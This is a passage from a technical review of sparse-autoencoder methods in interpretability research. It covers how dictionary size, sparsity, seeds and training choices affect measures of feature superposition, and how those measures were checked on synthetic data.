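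Larger networks also need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues fitted SAEs to models of different sizes built like GPT-4. At a fixed k, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents helped them less. Using the same dictionary size for a small and a large network would therefore make the large one look worse for reasons that may be unrelated to superposition.

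The choice of k is harder to justify than the choice of n. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, mentions a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents for most models. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, replied that the true number might be much higher. A wrong L0 can distort the latents themselves, and error alone is a poor guide to the right value. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, fitted SAEs to GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. In the largest dictionary, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89 but made rare latents less dependable. A rare latent that was active on a sentence stayed active on a paraphrase 65 per cent of the time at k = 32, but only 50 per cent at k = 128. Dictionary size changed this rate by less than two percentage points.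 The drop at higher k matters for a study of pruning because the toy model drops rare features first.

### Seeds

Two SAEs fitted to the same activations from different random starts can learn substantially different latents. Comparing two networks therefore requires more than one SAE per network, because the difference between the networks may be no larger than the difference between two fits to one of them. Huang and colleagues used three seeds for each combination of settings, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* used eight runs of a single configuration. McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for just one combination of dictionary size and L0 in some of their model families, so users of published SAEs often can't check how much the latents vary between fits.

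More SAE seeds can't make up for too few networks. Suppose that a study has N pairs of networks and r SAEs per network. Let σ_p be the spread of the true difference between pairs, and σ_a the spread between SAEs fitted to the same network. The variance of the average measured difference is then

σ_p²/N + 2σ_a²/(rN).

Adding SAEs reduces only the second term. With five pairs and three SAEs each, adding more SAEs makes sense if fits to the same network differ a lot, and adding more pairs makes sense if they are mostly similar.

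### What researchers have done at production scale

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of at most 131,072 latents to a one-layer model. By May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had fitted dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. They used the L1 variant, with λ = 5. In each dictionary an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. About 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million latents in use, so the largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but about 11 times as many in use.

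A month later, Gao and colleagues reported a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, fitted to GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. Only 7 per cent of its latents were dead, compared with up to 90 per cent in SAEs without countermeasures. They credit this to starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. But when they substituted the SAE's reconstruction for the real activations, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of its compute.

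Both networks are now more than two years old, and companies have replaced them several times. The large efforts that followed were on open models, which are smaller but can be studied by anyone. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The SAEs have over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap, and each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. McDougall and colleagues extended this to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers in each model have residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million, with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150.

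Much of the research in 2026 has used networks of similar or smaller size. Ghosh and colleagues worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues checked their GPT-2 findings on Gemma 2 9B. Evidence from production-scale networks still comes largely from the two 2024 studies, and outsiders can't refit either SAE because the networks are private.

### What it costs

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, and larger dictionaries also need more steps. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary eight times as large therefore needs about four times as many tokens and about 31 times as much compute. In the table above, going from 131,072 to 1,048,576 latents at k = 32 reduces the error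 from 0.42 to 0.36. Templeton and colleagues saved some compute by not training to convergence. They chose the number of latents and steps that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

Running the large network to produce activations also takes compute, and the activations have to be stored. *Gemma Scope* used more than 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Google DeepMind's second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters across SAEs and related tools.

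Comparing networks requires many SAEs. The ResNet-18 test needs 30, three for each of ten networks. Training each on 500 million activations, a common amount for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, would take 15 billion activations in total, about as many as the most heavily trained single SAE in *Gemma Scope*. This is feasible for small networks. For production-scale networks, training the SAEs may not be the main obstacle, because someone would first have to train several pairs of such networks, one of each pair adversarially.

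### Which settings have to match

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs fitted to different amounts of data from the same network will converge on the same latents as the data increases, if three conditions hold. Both runs must have the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism, loss weights and mix of inputs; training must reach the best fit; and there must be only one set of latents that achieves it. A comparison between two networks needs at least the first condition, because otherwise the SAEs could differ even if the networks did not.

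| Setting | What to hold equal | What a mismatch can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and site | Same position in both networks | A change in the number of features, caused by depth |
| Inputs | Same examples, unaltered, in the same proportions | Features gained or lost because one SAE saw more of them |
| Scale | Same procedure, with one constant for each network | More or fewer latents |
| Variant and dictionary | Same rule, same number of latents and same treatment of dead ones | A change in error or in F |
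| Training | Same number of steps, with a check that both have converged | Higher error in whichever network is harder to fit |
| Tuning | Same range of learning rates tried for both | An advantage for the network with more tuning |

Two dictionaries of 4,096 latents effectively differ in size if 5 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other are dead. The dead latents may mean that the second network has fewer features, or that training went badly, so researchers should report the dead share next to any count. L0 is not directly comparable between dictionaries of different sizes, so *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also reports the percentage of each dictionary that is active.

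Researchers can match the remaining property, sparsity, in two ways. They can give both SAEs the same sparsity penalty and let L0 vary, so that each SAE activates another latent only when the improvement in reconstruction outweighs that penalty. Or they can fix the same L0 for both and let the reconstruction error vary, so that each SAE activates the same number of latents on average, regardless of how much the last one improves reconstruction.

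Suppose two networks have the same number of features, all perpendicular and equally strong, but 20 are active on each input in the first network and 40 in the second. An SAE with k = 32 rebuilds the first network perfectly, but in the second it has to leave out 8 of the 40 active features, an error of 20 per cent. Someone using error as a proxy for superposition would conclude that the second network has more, although neither has any. If the SAEs were instead trained with an equal and fairly small sparsity penalty, without a fixed k, both would rebuild their networks about equally well, and their L0 values of 20 and 40 would show the actual difference, which is how often the features are active.

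An equal penalty can mislead in other cases, such as when a network keeps all its features but represents half of them more faintly. The faint ones may fall below the λ/2 cut-off, and L0 then drops as if the network had lost them. An SAE with a fixed L0 could still keep them. L0 is also unstable under an L1 penalty. Researchers at Anthropic report that training an SAE with half as many latents for twice as long changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1 per cent but lowered L0 by 30 per cent. A 30 per cent difference in L0 between two networks would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

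The safest approach is to fit SAEs at several values of L0 and compare the curves of error against L0. If the robust network has lower error at every value, the result does not depend on which value the researcher picked. If the curves cross, the answer depends on k, and fitting SAEs only at k = 32 would not reveal this. For the ResNet-18s, adding k = 16 and k = 64 would raise the number of SAEs from 30 to 90. The main test should still be the prediction about F at k = 32, because researchers have to choose k, like the layer, before they see the results.

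## Measuring how much superposition a layer has

The prediction for the ResNet-18s is about F, the effective number of features. Other studies of trained networks use SAE error, L0 or the number of latents in use. All of these are proxies for a quantity that researchers can calculate directly only in a toy model.

### Features per dimension

In a toy model, the usual measure of superposition is features per dimension:

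‖W‖² / m = Σᵢ |wᵢ|² / m

Here ‖W‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries in W, which is also the sum of the squared lengths of its columns. A column's length is near 1 if the model represents the corresponding feature and near 0 if it drops it, so the sum is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing by the hidden width m gives features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

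Gorton and Lewis print the divisor as n, their symbol for the number of features. Their toy models have 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. Dividing by 100 would give the fraction of features represented, which can't rise much above 1, yet they treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition. The divisor should be the number of hidden dimensions, 20, and the n is presumably a misprint.

Even with the right divisor, the measure only approximates the number of features per dimension. In the trained pentagon, each column has a length of about 1.17 and a squared length of 1.37, so the measure is 3.4, while the actual number is 2.5 (five features in two dimensions). The measure is too high because the model lengthens its columns to make up for the negative bias. Counting the columns longer than one half and dividing by two would give 2.5, but this method would also count two merged features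 separately.

The measure requires the true W, which maps features to dimensions. A trained layer's weight matrix can't replace it, because that matrix maps neurons to neurons and its scale is arbitrary. The toy model uses the same W to store features and to read them back, which keeps the columns near length 1. In an ordinary ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged but quadruples ‖W‖² for the first of those layers. Bereska and colleagues criticise the measure for this sensitivity to scale.

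An SAE's dictionary D can't replace W either. If every latent direction has length 1, ‖D‖² is the number of latents, so the measure would be 8 for every network in the ResNet-18 test. Bereska and colleagues tried the formula on the weights of SAEs fitted to toy models and got values between 0.1 and 0.7, but the correct values were between 1 and 4.

Overlap between latents is no better a measure, because a large dictionary guarantees some overlap. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound: if d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their squared overlaps sum to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. The pentagon's squared overlaps sum to exactly this minimum, 7.5. For 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least 0.04, whatever the network represents.

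One could also use the activations' covariance matrix to count the directions in which they vary. A layer of width m has at most m such directions, so this count cannot be used to detect more features than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues tried a related analysis of which latents are active together, and report that it failed because of the same limit. Their argument holds for the latents' scores before the ReLU but not always for their activities after it. For example, if a one-dimensional layer stores h = f₁ − f₂, the latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) have a covariance matrix of rank 2.

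### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues start from the latents' activities instead. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the network on many inputs and add up each latent's activity over all of them.
2. Divide by the total for all latents to get latent i's share: pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼₛ|, where s runs over the inputs.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and take its exponential: F = exp(H(p)).
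4. Divide by the layer's width, which they call N: ψ = F/N.

In an image classifier such as ResNet-18, each position in the image counts as a separate sample. An edge latent that is active all over a photograph therefore still counts as one latent, with a large share.

Suppose that three latents have total activities of 40, 20 and 20, so that p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Then

H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04

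and F = exp(1.04) = 2.83. F is a little below 3 because one latent has more than an equal share. In a layer with two dimensions ψ would be 1.41, and in a layer with four it would be 0.71.

F belongs to a family of measures called Hill numbers, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a habitat effectively has. These measures differ in how much they discount rare species, or here rarely active latents. In the example, a plain count gives 3, F gives 2.83, and 1/Σpᵢ² gives 2.67. The choice matters much more in a real dictionary. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions, Bereska and colleagues found 21,000 active latents but an F of 5,600. Dividing each by 512 gives 41 active latents per dimension and a ψ of 11. They also report 10,000 effective features, 20 times the number of neurons, for what appears to be the same layer.

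### Does F count dimensions?

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. On this interpretation, a layer with ψ above 1 must lose information. They base the interpretation on Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the shortest average length of a message that names one item, when item i has probability pᵢ.

But a layer has to carry the strengths of several features at once, and the theorem limits the length of a message, not the number of dimensions. A single neuron with 200 distinguishable levels could indicate any one of 200 equally likely features, so F would be 200 even though one dimension would be enough. Shi and colleagues treat this kind of capacity separately because it depends on the layer's numerical precision as well as its width.

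The interpretation also fails when features have directions, as in the toy model. Take three features with equal total activity, so that F is 3. How many dimensions are needed to recover them exactly depends on which of them occur together:

- If all three are always present at the same strength, one dimension is enough, because one number gives all three values.
- If no two are ever present together, two dimensions are enough. Shi and colleagues show that with directions at 120 degrees to one another, a ReLU readout recovers each feature exactly at every strength.
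- If the features can appear in any combination and at any strengths, they need three dimensions.

The shares are the same in all three cases because they depend only on each feature's total activity. The distribution of activation magnitudes therefore does not determine how many dimensions are needed. When no two features occur together, a two-dimensional layer has a ψ of 1.5 but loses nothing.

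ψ can also fall below 1 when a layer does have superposition. If one of these three features is eight times as active in total as each of the others, then p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives F = 1.89 and ψ = 0.95, even though the three features still share two dimensions. So ψ = 1 is not a reliable boundary between layers with and without superposition.

The shares themselves have a smaller problem. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, subtracting about λ/2 from each active latent, and this doesn't cancel out of the shares. Bereska and colleagues argue instead that the penalty makes a latent's activity proportional to its contribution to the reconstruction. Their appendix gives the best activity as that contribution divided by λ, a constant factor that would cancel.

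F can also be large when a layer has no features. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has dense, random activations, with every direction equally likely, and the latents of an SAE fitted to it are evenly spaced around the circle and share the same bias. By symmetry, all the latents have equal shares, so F equals the number of latents. ψ is then 8 with 16 latents and 80 with 160.

The sparsity penalty favors using every available latent, because each increase in the number of latents lowers the penalty a little. If the SAE builds each activation vector from its two nearest latents, their total activity averages 1.27 times the vector's length with four latents, 1.05 times with eight and 1.01 times with 16.

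In a real SAE on a wide layer, some latents would die and others would get unequal shares. This would bring F below the size of the dictionary, though only an experiment can show by how much. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that SAE metrics should be compared between a trained network and one with random weights, to separate what the network learned from the effects of its architecture and data. F should be tested this way and also on purely random activations, because even a network with random weights passes on some of the structure of its inputs.

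Bereska and colleagues warn that F works best when latents are sparse and fairly balanced and the SAE reconstructs the layer well. Dense activations, they note, make it less accurate. They also call F a proxy for the complexity of a representation rather than a literal count. But a researcher studying an unfamiliar layer doesn't know in advance whether its features are sparse. Reconstruction error provides a partial check, because a few latents can't rebuild dense random activations well in a wide layer. F is therefore much more informative when researchers report explained variance with it.

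If F is lower in all five robust ResNet-18s, we can directly conclude that their activity is concentrated in fewer latents. We would need a further inference to conclude that they represent fewer features or pack them less densely.

### Reconstruction error at a fixed L0

Not all of Gorton and Lewis's reasons for using SAE error as a proxy for superposition depend on features overlapping. For example, having more features to model raises the error if the dictionary is too small to hold them all, whether or not the features overlap.

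They expect more features to be active on each input, but this assumes that each feature stays about as common as before. Suppose one layer has 100 features, each present on 10 per cent of inputs, and another layer of the same width has 1,000 features, each present on 0.5 per cent. On average, 10 features are active in the first layer and 5 in the second. If the features are independent, an SAE with k = 8 has too few active latents on about two thirds of inputs to the first layer, but on only 7 per cent of inputs to the second. So the layer with ten times as many features could well have the lower error. This is a serious problem for the proxy because sparser features produce more superposition in the toy model.

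Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their inference would fail if some other change to a network could lower SAE error, and write that they have no hypothesis for what that change could be. One candidate is concentrating the variance in fewer dimensions. If a layer's activations follow a bell curve with equal variance in r perpendicular directions and none in the rest, the layer has no sparse features and no superposition. Suppose an SAE has two latents for each of these directions, one for positive and one for negative values, and keeps the 32 largest on each input. It then fails to reproduce roughly the following share of the variance.

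| Directions with variance (r) | Error at k = 32 |
|---|---|
| 128 | 28% |
| 64 | 7% |
| 32 | 0% |

A researcher using error as a proxy would conclude that superposition fell sharply from the first row to the last. A network that had learned to ignore fine detail in its inputs might change in this way, but whether adversarial training does this is an empirical question.

Gorton and Lewis standardise each network's activations with its own mean and standard deviation, but the networks can still differ in how many directions their activations vary along. If half of a layer's channels were copies of the other half, every channel could have the same mean and spread after standardisation, but the layer would vary in only half as many directions as it has channels. The participation ratio, (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², would show this difference, where vᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The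 ratio equals r when r directions have equal variance and the rest have none. If a robust network has both a lower SAE error and a lower participation ratio, the error alone is weak evidence of less superposition.

Gorton and Lewis also argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation. That is reasonable, but the hypothesis deserves less credit if the other explanation predicts the same result just as strongly.

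### L0 and the number of live latents

L0 measures how many latents a typical input activates, not how many features share the layer. If every latent matched one feature, L0 would equal the number of features multiplied by how often each is present. Twenty features that are always present give an L0 of 20, and so do 2,000 features that are each present on 1 per cent of inputs. In a layer with 500 dimensions, only the first set could have a separate dimension for each feature.

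L0 is more useful for comparing different inputs to the same network through the same SAE, because the dictionary and scale then stay fixed. Gorton and Lewis did this with ResNet-18 and found that L0 in the last stage rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 on images altered by a strong, multi-step attack. They take the rise as a sign that attacks exploit interference between features. But an SAE trained only on ordinary activations might also activate more latents simply because the altered images produce unfamiliar ones.

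The number of live latents, those active at least once in a sample, depends heavily on the dictionary, even though it seems the closest measure to a count of features. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues fitted to Claude 3 Sonnet had about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest, although both were fitted to the same layer. The count also depends on the sample. If a latent has a one in 10 million chance of being active on each token, independently of other tokens, it has a 37 per cent chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

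Rare latents add much less to F than to the live count. If 1,000 common latents share 99 per cent of a dictionary's activity equally, and 1,000 rare ones share the remaining 1 per cent equally, the live count is 2,000 and F is 1,058. If the network then stops representing the 1,000 rare features, the live count falls by half, but F falls only to 1,000. Since the toy model drops rare features first, a study of pruning that reports only F could miss most of the loss.

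### Features that a decoder can recover

Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, a measure based directly on whether features are usable. It is the size of the largest set of features that meets the survey's definition of superposition (overlapping directions that one decoder can read), divided by m. The researcher has to state the kind of decoder and a tolerance ε. A feature counts as recovered if the decoder reproduces at least 1 − ε of its variance (R² ≥ 1 − ε).

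For the two features stored as f₁ − f₂, each present with probability 0.05, a ReLU decoder has an R² of 0.947 on both. The packing degree is therefore 2 at ε = 0.1, but 0 at ε = 0.05, because neither feature qualifies. With a linear decoder, R² is 0.5 and the packing degree is 0 at either tolerance. Researchers using this definition must state their decoder and tolerance, whereas the formula for F includes no decoder or tolerance for recovering features.

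The packing degree also distinguishes cases that have the same F. For example, the three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions have a packing degree of 1.5 with a ReLU decoder if no two ever occur together. If all three always occur together at equal strength, the activation vector is always zero and the packing degree is 0. F, calculated from the true features, is 3 in both cases.

A layer can have a low packing degree even when all its features are recoverable. For example, ten perpendicular features in ten dimensions have a packing degree of 0 because none of them overlap, yet a decoder can recover all of them perfectly. Only a value above 1 means that the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions.

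The calculation requires knowing the features and their directions, which is the main obstacle in a trained network. Researchers could approximate it by labelling many properties of the inputs, training one decoder of a stated kind to predict them all, and counting how many it recovers on new inputs. For a layer with 512 dimensions, they would need more than 512 labelled properties to have any chance of getting a value above 1. A lower count would not rule out superposition, because the labels might leave out features that the network represents.

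The choice of properties can also make a layer appear to have superposition when it has none. Suppose a layer stores ten on-off features in ten perpendicular directions. A nonlinear decoder can recover those ten and also the property "a or b" for each of the 45 possible pairs. That makes 55 properties, or 5.5 per dimension, in a layer with no superposition. The labelled properties should therefore not be combinations of one another. The decoder also has to be fairly simple. A powerful one could recognise a dog from the raw pixels, which would show only that the decoder can compute the property.

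The table compares the measures.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can mistake for superposition | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | The true W | Columns lengthened to offset a negative bias | Roughly how many features a toy model stores per dimension |
| F and ψ | SAEs with matching settings | A larger dictionary; dense random activations; activity shared more evenly | One network spreads its activity over more latents than another |
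| SAE error at fixed L0 | SAEs with the same dictionary size and L0 | Variance in more dimensions; noise; more features present per input | A few latents reconstruct one network's activations better than another's |
| L0 | SAEs with matching sparsity penalties and activation scales | Inputs with more features present; activations unlike the SAE's training data | One set of inputs activates more latents than another |
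| Live latents | An SAE and a stated sample of inputs | A larger dictionary; a larger sample | How many latents of a given dictionary are in use |
| Packing degree | Known features and directions, a decoder and a tolerance | Properties that are combinations of others; a decoder that computes the property itself | A layer has more recoverable features than dimensions, if the value is above 1 |

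## Checking the method on networks whose features are known

Researchers can check an SAE, and any measure calculated from it, on activations whose features they chose. They either train a toy model or generate activation vectors directly by adding up chosen feature directions. The SAE receives only the activation vectors, as it would with a trained network. After fitting the SAE, the researchers compare its latents with the true feature directions, and the latents' activities with the true feature values.

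### Scores for recovery

The most common scores compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each true direction wᵢ, the researcher finds the latent direction dⱼ with the highest cosine. Averaging over all n features gives the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, dⱼ)

Some studies instead report the share of features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. Either way, one latent can count as the best match for several features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this with a score called MCC, which pairs each latent with at most one feature and then averages the cosines of the pairs. They also measure how well each latent detects its closest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the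 feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

A cosine is hard to interpret unless the researcher knows how high it would be for random directions. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given feature, so 0.8 is a demanding threshold. In 8 dimensions, 128 random directions match about 11 per cent of features at 0.9, if the researcher ignores the cosine's sign. Low-dimensional toy models therefore make feature recovery look easier than it is.

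### The first tests and the validation of F

Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an early test in 2022. They generated activations from twice as many random feature directions as dimensions, with some features more common than others and some correlated. The SAE recovered nearly all of the features with L1 penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 and dictionaries one to eight times as large as the number of features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too small, the SAE could reach a low error but recover the features poorly, as the researchers had thought it might. They then applied the method to a small six-layer language model, and the results differed enough from the synthetic ones that they wanted further experiments to find out why.

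Bereska and colleagues checked F, their effective feature count, rather than individual directions. They trained 100 toy models, each storing 20 features in 5 neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost 0 to almost 1. They calculated reference values for superposition from each model's weights, then fitted an SAE with 40 latents to 10,000 of the model's activation vectors and calculated F from the latents' activities. Across the 100 models, the correlation between F and the reference values was 0.94.

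This is good evidence that F can distinguish very different amounts of superposition, but weaker evidence that it can detect small differences, because the models covered nearly the whole range of sparsity. If their true values were spread evenly between 1 and 4 features per dimension, a correlation of 0.94 would leave a typical error of about 0.3 in an estimate for one model and 0.4 in the difference between two. If adversarial training lowered the true value from 2.5 to 2.25, comparing a single pair of networks would not reliably show the change unless the errors in the two estimates largely cancelled. The correlation also does not show that F's absolute values are right, since a measure that always gave twice the true number would have a correlation of 1.

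Bereska and colleagues found that the correlation held over a broad range of settings but weakened with very strong penalties and with dictionaries that were too small or very large. They attribute these failures to the toy models and the SAE training rather than to F. However, someone studying a trained network cannot calculate the correlation and so cannot tell when it has weakened.

Their second check used networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on three sparse parity tasks. Each task is to decide whether four particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They increased the dictionary from 32 to 1,024 latents to see whether F would keep rising. With L1 penalties of 0.1 or more, F levelled off, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, F rose over the whole range, which they interpret as feature splitting.

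A researcher can repeat this check on a trained network, because it does not require knowing the features. But levelling off shows only that F no longer depends on dictionary size. A penalty strong enough to stop feature splitting may also remove faint features, which would make F level off at too low a value. The threshold of 0.1 also doesn't transfer to other networks, because the effect of an L1 penalty depends on the scale of the activations.

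### Good reconstruction with poor recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the problem harder by placing 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present in each activation vector. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the synthetic data. They counted a feature as recovered if its highest cosine similarity with any latent was above 0.8.

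When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these three SAEs each explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

They then varied how common the features were, from about one occurrence in 16 vectors to one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

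A few features could account for so much of the variance because they occur so often. At these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the rarer half for only 0.7 per cent. Since the features have similar strengths when present, an SAE could miss the rarer 1,600 of the 3,200 features and lose less than 1 per cent of the variance. Explained variance is therefore almost useless for checking whether an SAE has found rare features, which are the ones the toy model drops first.

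Rarity doesn't explain the failures in the first setting, where all features were equally common. Another cause is that many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations if enough latents are active. The independent researcher Bal (2026) shows this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model with 32 features and 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of the features, of which about one was present on a typical input. Bal fitted TopK SAEs with 128 latents and counted a feature as matched at an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

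| Active latents (k) | Squared error | Represented features matched |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAE with the lowest error matches the fewest features, 11 per cent, which is what random directions would achieve. Thirteen latents are more than enough to rebuild an eight-dimensional vector, so their directions hardly matter for the error. The exact percentages are unreliable. When Bal later retrained the toy model and the k = 13 SAE with stricter control of the numerical calculations, 18 of the 22 features met the matching threshold. Bal attributes the change to training having reached different weights, but the change is far larger than the variation among the original three seeds. The L1 SAEs show the same trend, matching 77 per cent of features at an L0 of about 4 and 15 per cent at an L0 of about 15.

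### More realistic synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them present at once. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature (golden retriever) can be present only if a general one (dog) is. Some features are correlated, and a few are much more common than the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

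No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also activate more often when those features were absent.

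These scores are much better than those of Korznikov and colleagues, and the amount of interference may be part of the reason. Suppose every present feature has strength 1 and all directions are random. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, interference on the readout of an absent feature has a typical size of √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 absent features will then read above 1 by chance, twice the number of features present. With 34 features present in 768 dimensions, the typical size is 0.21, and absent features almost never read that high. Nobody knows which case is closer to a given trained network, because the number of features present at once is unknown.

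The data set can also be used to check directly whether SAE error is a good proxy for superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the features and an L0 of 25 fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Four types of SAE explained less of the variance when the features were packed into fewer dimensions, as the proxy requires. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, explained more, even though it recovered the features less well. It picks latents one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining error, and this flexibility lets it use accidental overlaps between directions. So whether more superposition raises or lowers the error depends on the type of SAE. The error also fell when the features were more strongly correlated, although the numbers of features and dimensions stayed the same. If adversarial training changed how often features occur together, the error could therefore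 change even if superposition had not.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this data set to test the scores themselves. It applies them to 35 ordinary SAEs, an oracle made from the first 4,096 true directions and their exact values, two SAEs with random weights, and one SAE whose directions have been shuffled among its latents. A reliable score should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs last. Shuffling doesn't change MMCS, because the dictionary still contains the same directions, or F, because the activities stay the same. It does ruin the reconstruction, which is another reason to report explained variance with F.

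### Under-training and inactive latents

Bal's audit found an error in how a toy model was trained, before any SAE was involved. A toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions doesn't need superposition, because each feature can have its own dimension. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of its features appeared to share dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82 per cent at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did. Very rare features appear in few training batches, so the shorter run ended before the model could separate them.

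Even a perfect SAE would have found overlapping directions in the model trained for 1,500 steps, so better SAE training could not have corrected the mistake. The same problem could affect a comparison between a robust and a standard network if one is closer to convergence than the other. Researchers should therefore check that both the networks and the SAEs have converged.

Bal also used an ablation test to check whether matched latents had the expected effects, presenting one feature alone, setting the matched latent's activity to zero, and measuring how much the toy model's output for that feature fell compared with its other outputs. In the k = 4 SAE, the median ratio was 169, so most matches were highly specific. But for 2 of the 22 features, the matched latent was never active when the feature was present, even though the cosine was above 0.999.

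Both of these features belonged to pairs stored in opposite directions, like the two in f₁ − f₂. A latent that points along the first feature in such a pair points directly away from the second. Bal's score ignores the sign, so it counts the latent as matching both features, even though the ReLU keeps the latent inactive when only the second is present. Since the SAE reconstructs its inputs well and activities can't be negative, other latents presumably represent the second feature. The result therefore reflects the score more than the SAE, and a signed cosine, which Korznikov and colleagues use, would avoid the mistake.

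Bal claims that in a badly fitted SAE, up to 77 per cent of the features that pass the 0.9 threshold have an inactive latent. That figure is 17 of the 22 features in the k = 13 SAE, but only one of those 17 passed the threshold. In the retrained version, 3 of the 18 features that passed had inactive latents. Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with directions estimated from example sentences. Only seven concepts matched a latent even at a cosine of 0.5, and one of those latents was never active on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often a matching latent is inactive.

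### When the true directions are the best solution

More data and longer training can help an SAE recover the true feature directions only if those directions minimise its loss. They guarantee recovery only if no other dictionary achieves an equally low loss. Features that meet both conditions are called identifiable.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study features so sparse that inputs with more than one present hardly matter. The reconstruction error is then zero if the latents active for each feature add up to that feature's direction. They show that many dictionaries can satisfy this condition when there are more latents than features. In their example with four features, the error is almost zero but no latent matches any feature.

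A tight enough limit on the number of active latents can remove this ambiguity. If only one latent may be active, it has to point along the feature to reconstruct it exactly, so zero error means the dictionary contains every true direction. With a limit of two, a pair of latents, one on each side of the feature, can reconstruct it just as well. An L1 penalty, which Tang and colleagues leave out of their analysis, would favour the single latent, just as it favours the true directions in the pentagon.

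Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent points midway between the features and is active for both, while the other is dead. The error is 1, although a better dictionary would bring it to 0. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone don't reduce the error, so training can get stuck there. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to known feature directions to help SAEs find the right solution. This is difficult in the networks where researchers need SAEs most, because they know few of those directions in advance.

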